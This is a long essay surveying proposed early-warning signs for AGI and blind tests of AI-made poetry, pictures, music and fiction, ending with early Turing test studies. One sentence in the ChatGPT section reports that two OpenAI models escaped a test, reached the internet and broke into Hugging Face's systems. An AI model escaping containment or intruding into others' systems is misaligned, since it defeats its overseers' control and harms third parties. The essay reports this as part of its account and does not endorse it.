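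He thought that people who hesitate over AI misread their own feelings in the same way, believing they are unsure about the danger when they are really unsure what others will think of them. As a test, he suggested imagining that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone on Earth agrees on the number and on what to do about it. If acting now seems much easier in that case, uncertainty about the date was not the reason for hesitating.

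### Why no result would work as an alarm

A skeptic can answer any AI achievement by saying that the task was easier than it looked, and Yudkowsky thought this was often true. People are bad at judging how much intelligence a task requires. If researchers believe that ten tasks are equally hard, the first one a machine does will probably be the one whose difficulty they overestimated most, so it will be weaker evidence of progress than they had expected. The AI effect therefore has a reasonable basis. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue's victory, from which people mostly learned that a program could play chess without general methods.

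He took AlphaGo more seriously because its methods were fairly general. But he pointed out that nobody has watched a thousand Earths develop AI and recorded how long AGI takes to arrive after a Go victory. Anyone could still argue that Go had been easy, and that argument could prevent agreement even if it was wrong.

Yudkowsky also considered what leading researchers had said would convince them that AGI was near: seeing how to build it with their current tools, no longer finding their own work difficult, or talking with a machine that struck them as really intelligent. He thought a machine that met the last condition would already be an AGI. He seems to have been wrong about this, since ChatGPT impressed many people in this way in 2022 and few of them concluded that AGI had arrived.

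### Why AGI can seem equally far away until the end

Yudkowsky argued against relying on experts to say that AGI is still distant, as people who wait for a sign usually do, because even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it badly. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one in Chicago.

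Most experts know less than Wright and Fermi did. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, but other researchers predict it from what they know themselves and how hard their work feels with current tools. Those tools improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks had barely managed five years earlier.

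An expert's estimate can also be reasonable and still give no warning. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 expects to need 20 more rolls, and still expects 20 just before the roll that succeeds. The same might be true of AGI forecasts if AGI depends on a few unpredictable insights. But if AGI depends on steady improvement that benchmarks can track, the expected wait should shrink as it gets closer.

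At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. One prediction was that no program would score 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas. It had about a year left when Yudkowsky wrote about the exchange, and it proved correct, although a program passed that mark about a year after the two years ended.

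Wright's and Fermi's forecasts are famous because they were so wrong, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. The researchers surveyed in 2016 did much better, at least in aggregate. But AGI would be a first-time event with no trend to extrapolate, and forecasters have done worst on events of that kind.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), who had led the surveys of AI researchers, agreed that people act less cautiously when others are watching, but doubted that fire alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people with calm companions stayed in the room even when a smoke alarm rang. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do, and left quickly once a fire warden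 in a vest told them to go.

Grace concluded that alarms mostly work in other ways. They wake people up, they make an unbearable noise, and in schools and dormitories they are backed by the authority of whoever made the rule that people must leave. That person made the rule calmly, long before any fire, and so without embarrassment.

She was also unsure that shame explains the original experiment. The students who stayed said they didn't think the smoke came from a fire. Many put it down to steam or air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas" that would make them answer the questionnaire honestly. In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, people were slower to help a stranger having a seizure if they thought others could hear it too, even though nobody could see how they responded.

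In her view, groups usually respond to danger in small steps. Somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person agrees, and a third gets up to look. She thought larger societies had done much the same. A few scientists worried that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, the US National Academy of Sciences supported them in a 1976 report, and several countries introduced bans. Concern about recombinant DNA also began with a few people, grew despite opposition from other scientists, and led to the Asilomar conference on the risks. Even a signal as clear as the bombing of Hiroshima did not bring a Japanese surrender before the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

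These examples show that people can take precautions without an alarm, but they are weaker evidence that people will do so in time. The slow international response to Covid is an obvious counterexample. Grace suspected that the coordinated response to AI would also come too late. She therefore advised people who wanted a fire alarm to build one by choosing measurable benchmarks in advance, getting authorities to agree on precautions to take once the benchmarks are met, and publicizing how far away the benchmarks are.

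### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, was more optimistic. In a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*, he proposed watching for early-warning signs, which he called "canaries." *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints the article with a critic's comments. Etzioni rejected the Turing test as a canary because he thought a pass would mean human-level AI had already arrived. He also rejected victories in games because people had framed each problem and designed each solution. He proposed four other achievements and wrote that until they began to appear, there was no reason to worry about AI turning evil.

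One of Etzioni's canaries, or early-warning signs, was the automatic formulation of learning problems. A teenager who wants to be independent decides to learn to drive, notices that parallel parking needs work, and practices it. Etzioni wrote that machines could not even remotely do this. Given a goal, AI agents can now do most of it. They decide which experiments to run, prepare data, train a model and change the plan when the results are poor. People still supply the overall goal and the computing power. Whether this sign has appeared depends on whether the machine must also set the goal.

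Self-driving cars that drove as well as people were another canary. Alphabet's Waymo provided more than 14 million driverless trips in 2025, and by its own figures its cars have about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. But robotaxis serve only areas their operators have prepared for, and remote staff advise them when they get stuck. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road because the traffic lights were out. Cars therefore drive as well as people in some cities, but not in general. People have argued about how robotaxis affect safety, traffic and jobs, and vandals have burned several, but few people have treated them as a warning about AGI.

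Etzioni's AI doctor would have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. In a Google study published in 2025, a system called AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 159 scenarios, and specialists rated it above primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures. However, the interviews took place by text, and nobody needed a physical examination. Since January 2026, Utah has let AI handle some prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only for listed medicines and with doctors checking some of the decisions. No AI yet has the full responsibilities of a family doctor, so this milestone has been at most partly met.

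The remaining canary was a limited Turing test, in which a machine holds a substantive conversation about a rich topic. To show how far off this was, Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." But three months before the article appeared, a language model had come close to human scores on Winograd schemas, with the help of training problems from Etzioni's own institute. He had made the mistake Yudkowsky described, by judging how far off the test was from an ordinary system's performance instead of the best one's. ChatGPT clearly passed the limited Turing test less than three years after the article.

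Etzioni expected "ample time" after a canary's death to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross. His critic replied that this work might take many years and should start before a canary died. The critic compared waiting to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak had begun to spread. More than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, over a thousand employees of AI companies wrote that the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of development. Etzioni may have been right that there would be time, but people did not use it as he had assumed.

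### Cremer and Whittlestone's causal maps

Etzioni had picked his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone borrowed the idea in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020) and proposed a systematic way to choose them, which they developed further in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). They looked for milestones that would make many other advances possible, since reaching one could mean faster progress was coming.

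The method begins with interviews. Machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of the route to human-level AI, so the interviewer asks about the limits of the techniques they use every day. Psychologists and animal behavior researchers describe abilities that machines lack. Each missing ability becomes a milestone. The experts then draw a map on which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks on the only route to something important.

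Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for machines that match an average adult at the mental skills needed for economically useful work. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science, and asked questions such as what deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would never be able to do. From the answers they identified 34 milestones, including grammar and causal reasoning. They then drew the map without the experts and called it preliminary.

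One of their three canaries was "flexible memory," the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it and reuse it in new situations. On the map, an arrow leads to it from abstract representation, because a system can't store everything it sees in full detail. Five arrows lead away from it:

- to reinterpreting old information in the light of new information
- to learning from data that keeps changing
- to learning continually
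- to drawing analogies
- to acting in environments where rewards are unclear or come late

This early-warning sign has partly appeared. Current models can keep notes, search them and work from very long documents. The predicted link to handling unclear environments also looks right, since OpenAI's model did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once it could keep its earlier reasoning. But most models still do not learn continually as people do, because their networks stay fixed after training and only their notes change.

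Another canary was "positing unobservables," or reasoning about things nobody can see directly, such as a person's intentions. Judged by behavior, models have passed it. They discuss people's motives fluently, and the best can work out the hidden rules and goals of the ARC games.

The last canary, the ability to break what a system perceives into separate, reusable concepts, is harder to judge. Cremer and Whittlestone expected it to lead to grammar and mathematical reasoning. Models have now mastered grammar and produced important proofs, so either they acquired this ability or they never needed it. Nobody announced that it had appeared, because it is a property of a network's inner workings and had no agreed test. It is of little use as an early warning if observers can recognize it only from the advances it was supposed to precede.

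Cremer and Whittlestone also sketched how to look for warnings of voter manipulation by AI. They supposed that campaigns were held back because people stop talking to an automated account once they recognize it. If so, better conversational ability would be the warning sign. Language models can now pass for people in short exchanges, so that barrier has largely gone, but the effect of automated accounts on elections was disputed in 2021 and remains hard to measure. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged two further problems with their method. A warning sign may appear too late to leave time for a response, and a good map of the steps toward advanced AI could help people build it sooner.

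### ChatGPT and the calls to slow down

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the best candidate for a public fire alarm. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that some people saw it as partly a fire alarm, because it raised public awareness of AI and was followed by a large increase in attention to safety. Similar language models had existed for months without attracting much attention, but anyone could try ChatGPT, so people reacted to their own experience rather than to a score.

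In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading laboratory stopped, and many researchers called the letter alarmist. The letter's supporters still had to risk looking foolish, which a fire alarm should prevent.

In 2026, calls for the ability to slow AI development came from inside the industry. In June, Anthropic published research on AI that improves itself. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, quote the company as wanting the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous work. In the third week of July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. On July 28, in the statement Pacing the Frontier (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked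 the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI*. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development*). In September Amodei called outright for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk.

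No benchmark result prompted the July statement. The year's two most striking results, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 and the Navier–Stokes proof, both came later. The signatories said they acted because the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which the companies' own staff were best placed to see. The Hugging Face break-in added urgency. Altman linked his remarks to it, and Nvidia responded by forming a coalition to develop security tools. But the break-in may not have started the campaign, because employees were already circulating the petition before its release.

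Benchmarks played a smaller part. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, said she signed partly because of CyberGym and ExploitGym, which test whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. The results probably mattered more to people who ran such tests than to the public. The tests also measured a directly dangerous ability, so nobody had to settle whether a high score meant AGI.

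Yudkowsky was right that no single result would persuade everyone. His stronger claim, that people would never be able to call AGI imminent without embarrassment until it existed, has held up less well. He had expected the heads of major AI laboratories to keep dismissing such fears almost to the end, but in 2026 several of them were publicly asking for ways to slow down. He could reply that he had allowed for blatant signs shortly before AGI, and that 2026 may be shortly before AGI. That defense is hard to refute, but it makes his claim much less informative.

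Grace's account fits these events better. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Yudkowsky had described establishing common knowledge as the function of a fire alarm, but here people did it by signing together, so nobody had to go first.

The wording also helped. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories asked only for preparation. People could therefore sign without believing it was time to slow down, or agreeing about what might go wrong. OpenAI supported the statement on these terms, saying that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The statement gave no test result or other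 measurable threshold for deciding when that point had come, although Grace had advised people to agree on one in advance.

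## Art, music and writing that pass for human work

None of Etzioni's canaries involved making art. People who saw creativity as a sign of human-level intelligence usually expected machines to master calculation, games and routine work first. The belief that machines can't create is much older than electronic computers.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She thought it might one day compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between notes in a form it could process. But she wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, the credit for a machine's poem belongs to whoever wrote the program.

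Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, because someone can know a machine's rules without knowing everything that follows from them. He also proposed machines that learn, and predicted that their teachers would often have little idea of what was going on inside them. A poem by such a machine would be harder to credit to its programmer, who could not have planned it.

### Two Lovelace tests

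Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned the objection into a criterion. They complained that the Turing test encourages programmers to trick judges, as the Loebner contestants had done. A machine passes their Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

- It produces a work, such as a story.
- It could repeat the process that led to the work, so the result is not a fluke such as a hardware fault.
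- Its designers cannot explain how it produced the work.

A machine's designers, rather than an audience, decide whether it has passed. A program written by hand can almost never meet the last condition, because an engineer with enough time can trace every step.

Neural networks make the condition hard to apply. An engineer can explain in general that a language model writes a poem by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next word and picking one. But nobody can explain in similar detail why a particular poem ends with a particular image. If the general explanation is enough, perhaps no program can ever pass. If the designers need the detailed one, almost every chatbot passes, even when its poems are bad. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), which discusses Bringsjord's test, rejects the second reading, arguing that a surprising result is not necessarily creative.

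Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proposed a more practical version in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014). A human evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of requirements stated in ordinary language. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct the boy, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine succeeds if the evaluator agrees that the result is a story and meets the requirements. A referee rejects any challenge that would be unrealistic for an average person to meet.

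The evaluator then sets harder challenges until the machine fails. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) describes the final score as the average number of challenges passed per evaluator. If n_i is the number that the machine passes before it fails evaluator i, and there are k evaluators, then

score = (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_k) / k

In a 2014 New Scientist interview, *How Creative Is Your Computer?*, Riedl called the Turing test too easy and argued that creativity should be the benchmark of humanlike intelligence. His own test scores a machine by the average number of challenges it passes per evaluator, so one that passes four from one evaluator, six from another and eleven from a third scores 7. Current language models can write his example story about a talking cat in seconds. The test doesn't require the story to be good, and it has no pass mark, so it can be used to compare systems but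 not to show that any has reached human level.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. In *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work she distinguished three ways of reaching one:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image or a collage does.
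- Exploratory creativity produces something new within an accepted style, such as another fugue that follows the rules of fugues.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules of a style, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he wrote music without a home key.

Each of Boden's kinds of creativity implies a different judge, though she meant them as a classification of ideas, not a test. For combination, any reader can judge whether an image is fresh. For exploration, anyone who knows fugues can judge whether a new one is good. A transformation can take decades to judge, because other artists have to take up the new rules. Almost all blind tests concern combination and exploration, because their judges decide whether a work resembles what people already make, so a machine that broke with every known style would probably do badly in them.

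### Cope's imitations of Bach and Chopin

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter made an even bolder prediction about music than about chess. He wrote that a program able to compose music as beautiful as Chopin's or Bach's would have to wander the world on its own, struggle through life and feel every moment of it.

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began writing a program to compose music in 1981 because he was stuck on an opera. The program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), cut pieces by a single composer into short fragments, labeled each fragment by its function in the music, and looked for patterns that recurred across several pieces, which Cope called signatures. It then built a new piece by joining fragments whose notes connected smoothly and placing the signatures where the composer would have used them.

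Hofstadter came across EMI in the mid-1990s, played one of its Chopin-style mazurkas on his own piano, and was shaken. He began giving lectures in which a pianist played real and imitation pieces and the audience had to tell them apart. At the Eastman School of Music, where many listeners were trained musicians, most thought EMI's mazurka was by Chopin. At the University of Oregon in 1997, an audience heard a piece by Bach and two imitations, one by EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The listeners thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer.

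These demonstrations used only a few pieces each, but they refuted the prediction because EMI had no experience of struggle. Hofstadter considered three explanations and disliked them all: that Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. He took some comfort in EMI's dependence on earlier composers for its styles.

EMI could not pass the original Lovelace test, because Cope could explain how it worked and did so in his books. He also contributed to the results by selecting the few chorales that audiences heard, out of the thousands the program could produce in an afternoon.

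### Poems that readers take for human work

Readers today are about as bad at telling language models' writing from human work as those audiences were with EMI's music. *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026) ran a poetry test with a panel that knew English poetry. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) tested a model that people had coached in a poetry workshop and named Naomi Efron. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the largest experiments in 2024 with ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyzed one of those experiments.

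| Test | AI poems | Readers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* | Three-quarters of the poems judged | 16 with knowledge of poetry | 45% |
| *Creating a digital poet* | 18, chosen partly for variety | 50 | 51% |
| Porter and Machery, first experiment | The first five that ChatGPT wrote in the style of each of ten poets | 1,634 | 46.6% |
| Porter and Machery, second experiment | Five in the styles of different poets | 230 | 47.3% |

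Readers in Porter and Machery's first experiment scored too low to have been guessing. Each reader judged ten poems, half by AI and half by poets from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky. With 16,340 judgments, guessing would almost always give a score between 49 and 51 percent, so the readers must have been using misleading clues. Porter and Machery thought that people preferred the AI poems because they found them easier to understand, and mistook difficulty in the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

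The reanalysis fits this explanation. Readers in the second experiment rated each poem before guessing who had written it. Chen and colleagues found that each additional point on the seven-point scale raised the probability that a reader would answer "human" by 11.5 percentage points, whether or not a person had written the poem. Because the AI poems received higher ratings, this habit led readers to guess wrong.

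The 2026 panel did even worse relative to its task. It gave 320 verdicts, 240 of them on AI poems, so calling every poem AI-written would have been right 75 percent of the time. With only 16 readers, the panel's exact accuracy means little.

### Pictures and their admirers

In late 2024 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to sort 50 pictures into human work and AI work. His post *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* lists four styles of picture: Renaissance, nineteenth-century, abstract or modern, and digital. The 24 human pictures included works by Gauguin and Basquiat. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60 percent.

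People did slightly better with pictures than with poems. They judged 63 percent of the human pictures and 42 percent of the AI pictures to be human-made. The answer "human" thus had a likelihood ratio of 63/42, or 1.5, so one person's verdict was weak evidence of who had made a picture.

Chen and colleagues found in the full data that AI had made 56 percent of the pictures people named as their favorites, slightly more than its 52 percent share of the test. Even among the 1,106 respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favorite, and 80 percent of those who did believed that a person had made it. Respondents overall were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favorite, after adjusting for how human it looked to others and how often each respondent answered "human". People tend to decide that a person made the work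 they like, or perhaps they like it more because they have decided so, which means that preference and detection are not independent tests.

Alexander also quoted an artist who disliked AI art and said that the ornament in an AI picture of an ancient gate looked rich from a distance but made no sense up close. Unlike a vote, such a critique gives reasons that other people can check. But it works best on pictures with visible faults, and 91 percent of the people who hadn't chosen this one as their favorite had already recognized it as AI-made.

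### Music and the 97 percent

The most quoted figure about AI music comes from a 2025 Ipsos survey for the streaming service Deezer. About 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks and said which ones AI had generated. Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026) reports that 97 percent could not tell the difference.

Much of that 97 percent failure rate comes from the scoring, which appears to have counted respondents as able to tell only if they were right about all three tracks. Someone guessing at random would fail 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³). A 97 percent failure rate is still worse than chance, and would result if people judged each track correctly about 31 percent of the time. Perhaps respondents tended to assume that music is human-made, or perhaps these tracks were misleading, but three tracks are too few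 to tell.

The choice of songs can also determine whether listeners can tell AI music from human music. In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners heard one human song and one AI song and had to say which was which. They did no better than guessing when the songs were paired at random, but they could tell when the two were very similar, because they could compare details such as synthetic-sounding vocals without the distraction of a different genre. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) raises the more basic objection that passing for human in such tests doesn't show that a song is good.

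### Fiction read by writers and by everyone else

For prose, the result used to depend mainly on who was judging. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compares earlier studies and finds that ordinary readers often preferred AI writing, while literary experts consistently preferred human writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the best experiment on this question, which used both kinds of judges.

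Twenty-eight writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programs in creative writing, wrote excerpts of up to 450 words imitating 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

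At first, the writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while the general readers thought the AI excerpts were better written. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. After that, the writers chose the AI excerpt as better written 58 percent of the time and as closer to the author's style 74 percent of the time. General readers chose it 70 percent of the time for quality and 80 percent for style.

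Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the clichés and other habits that had bothered the writers. An AI-detection program recognized 97 percent of the original AI excerpts but only 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models. The median cost was $81 per author. The experts who found AI prose plainly worse in early 2025 had therefore judged only the default style of a few chatbots.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) give the judges' reasons in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* Their experiment seems to use the same writers, so it isn't independent confirmation. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. The writers agreed with each other much more often than the general readers did, which suggests they were applying shared standards. Some writers lost confidence in their taste when they learned which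 excerpts they had picked.

Experience with language models matters as well as expertise in literature. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that training raises people's accuracy at detecting AI text only to about 55 percent, but that people who use language models every day for writing can recognize AI-written nonfiction very well. In a 2025 experiment by Jenna Russell and colleagues, the majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one of 300 articles. Claims that people can't recognize AI writing are usually about people without this experience.

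Telling readers who wrote a text can change their opinion of it, which is why tests hide the author. Many studies have found that people like a work less once they hear that AI made it, but the effect is not universal. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average of 4.72 when the label named a human author and 4.52 when it named AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

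### Selection and length

In many blind tests, a person chooses the machine's best work, so the results partly reflect that person's judgment. Alexander took his AI pictures from people who make AI art, left out images with malformed hands or garbled text, and enlarged the test from 40 pictures to 50 because some submissions were so good.

A model can look much better than it is if a person selects its best work. Suppose only 5 percent of a model's poems could pass for the work of a good poet. Someone who generates 20 poems has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one that could, though they still have to recognize it. Porter and Machery avoided this selection by using the first poems ChatGPT produced, so their result is stronger evidence about the model alone.

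Researchers also select the human work. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) asked 144 people at Japanese universities to judge haiku by six models and prize-winning haiku by people. Using prize winners keeps the models from easily beating weak amateurs, but it sets a standard that most human poets don't meet either.

Short excerpts also make it easier for machine writing to pass as human. If a reader had a 10 percent chance of noticing something wrong in any 450 words, 90 percent of excerpts that length would pass. An 8,000-word passage is about 18 times as long, and if the faults were independent, it would pass only about 15 percent of the time (0.9¹⁸). A novel also needs a coherent plot, which readers can't judge from a short excerpt.

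There is some evidence that length matters. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers compared published translations of book excerpts of about 8,000 words with translations by a system of AI agents. They found the AI versions acceptable but preferred the human ones. Original fiction of that length should be harder, because a translator already has the plot and characters. However, the study did not fine-tune a model on each author's books, which had made a large difference to the short excerpts.

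### Songs and novels that sell

Sales avoid some of these problems because customers pay for whole songs and books, and nobody asks them to guess who made them. On November 13, 2026, the rock ballad "The Adult I Dreamed Of" reached No. 1 on Melon's Top 100, South Korea's most closely watched chart. The Korea Times' *AI music tops local chart* (2026) reports that two professional songwriters wrote the words and used the AI service Suno to generate the melody, arrangement and vocals. They then refined the melody and chords and corrected the Korean pronunciation in the vocals. The song was still No. 1 three days later, ahead of new releases by idol groups with organized fans, according to The Korea Daily's *AI music* (2026).

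In the United States the highest position is lower. "Rubberz," by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100 in the summer of 2026. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) reports that the AI company Treblo's own detector rated the song "very likely" to be a Treblo product. The rapper at first denied using AI. Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI* reports that he later said he had used it, but that it had nothing to do with the recording process. The 2016 survey asked about the American Top 40, so the milestone, which researchers expected around 2027, is close but still unmet.

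Earlier chart successes were weaker evidence. "Walk My Walk," by the AI act Breaking Rust, led Billboard's chart of country song downloads in November 2025. ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) reports that a song can appear on that chart with only about a thousand sales. In April 2026 an AI-generated song by the act IngaRose topped the iTunes sales chart, according to Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026).

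AI also has an enormous number of chances to produce a hit song. According to a pitch document that Billboard obtained, Suno generates 7 million songs a day, or about 2.6 billion a year. If one in 500 million became a hit, there would be about five hits a year, even if the average song was worthless. A hit therefore shows how successful the best of these songs can be after people have chosen, edited and promoted them.

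Rule changes may soon make the charts less informative. In July 2026 the three largest record companies proposed allowing a song on the charts only if a person had mainly created it and any AI tool used was licensed. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) reports that Australia barred wholly AI-generated songs from its charts in August. Where such rules apply, the absence of a fully AI-generated No. 1 will not be evidence that AI can't make one.

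AI has affected the book market more through the quantity of books than through individual successes. For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to daily Amazon sales. Novels with more than a quarter AI text were 20 percent of the titles, 12.1 percent of the sales and 10 percent of the best-selling twentieth. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful one sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000.

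The number of self-published novels with any sales in a quarter grew 19-fold over about three years, while revenue grew only ninefold. Between 2023 and 2025, revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres, even for novels without detectable AI text. These figures are not proof that AI caused the fall, but the fall was larger where AI books were more common. A blind test of quality would not have predicted this, because many mediocre books can reduce other authors' income even if none would win a comparison.

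AI writing can impress traditional publishers too, though the known cases are disputed. The Week's *When bots write books* describes a debut crime novel that 14 publishers bid for and one agreed to buy for more than $2 million. The deal collapsed in 2026 over suspicions about AI, though the author says he used it only for research. Either many professional editors failed to notice AI writing or people in publishing mistook a human novel for a machine's, so expert readers no longer have a reliable way to tell the two apart.

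### Is a good imitation original?

Almost every success in these tests involved a known style. The economist Scott Sumner, in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, compares Alexander's test to the career of Han van Meegeren, who fooled experts with forged Vermeers in the 1930s. Paintings by Rembrandt's pupils can still fool experts too. Nobody considers a forger or a pupil as creative as the master, because inventing a style is harder than copying it. Max Read adds that such a quiz measures reactions to image files without their context. The game designer Frank Lantz takes up this point in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*. For example, a Basquiat was original partly because of when and where he painted it.

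Data on novels give the objection some support. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for rare expressions, meaning those found in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the internet. Among top-selling novels, those with substantial AI text shared more of these expressions with existing books than those with none. The AI novels that earned more also shared more of them.

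The usual reply is that human artists also learn by imitation and that a machine can aim for novelty if asked. In 2017 Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues built a system of two neural networks, one that produced images and another, trained on about 80,000 paintings, that judged whether each image was art and which style it belonged to. The first network was trained to produce images that the second would accept as art but could not assign to a style. A small group of viewers took 53 percent of the results for human work, compared with 41 percent of real works from Art Basel 2016. The system was built to depart from known styles, though Lovelace could have answered that its designers had chosen that goal.

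Studies of writing show that AI ideas can make individual texts more novel while making literature as a whole less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated stories by people who could get up to five AI ideas about 8 percent higher for novelty than stories written without AI. But the stories written with AI ideas also resembled each other more. A reader may reasonably call one such story original, since the similarity is noticeable only across many stories.

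AlphaGo's unexpected move against Lee Sedol is a clearer case of machine originality, because the game showed that the move was good. The move was exploratory in Boden's terms, since the rules of Go stayed the same. Poems and pictures have no final score, so it is harder to settle whether a machine's are original.

There is no well-known case of a machine founding a style that human artists then widely adopted. Most human artists never do this either, so it isn't a fair requirement for human-level ability. It would also make a poor early warning, because a new style can take decades to be accepted. Schoenberg began writing music without a home key around 1908, and when he died in 1951 musicians were still arguing about whether he had been right.

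## Language models pass the Turing test, 2024 to 2026

An interrogator in a Turing test can follow up on a strange answer or set a trap, whereas judges in most blind tests of art and writing see only the finished work. A program that writes convincing poems may therefore still fail a Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, began testing language models in live conversation in 2023.

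### Two-party tests of GPT-4

Jones and Bergen ran their first experiment online and opened it to the public. They reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7 percent of games with its best set of instructions, and judged real people to be human in 66 percent.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled experiment with 500 paid participants. Each interrogator talked to one partner for five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, the older GPT-3.5 50 percent, ELIZA 22 percent and real people 67 percent.

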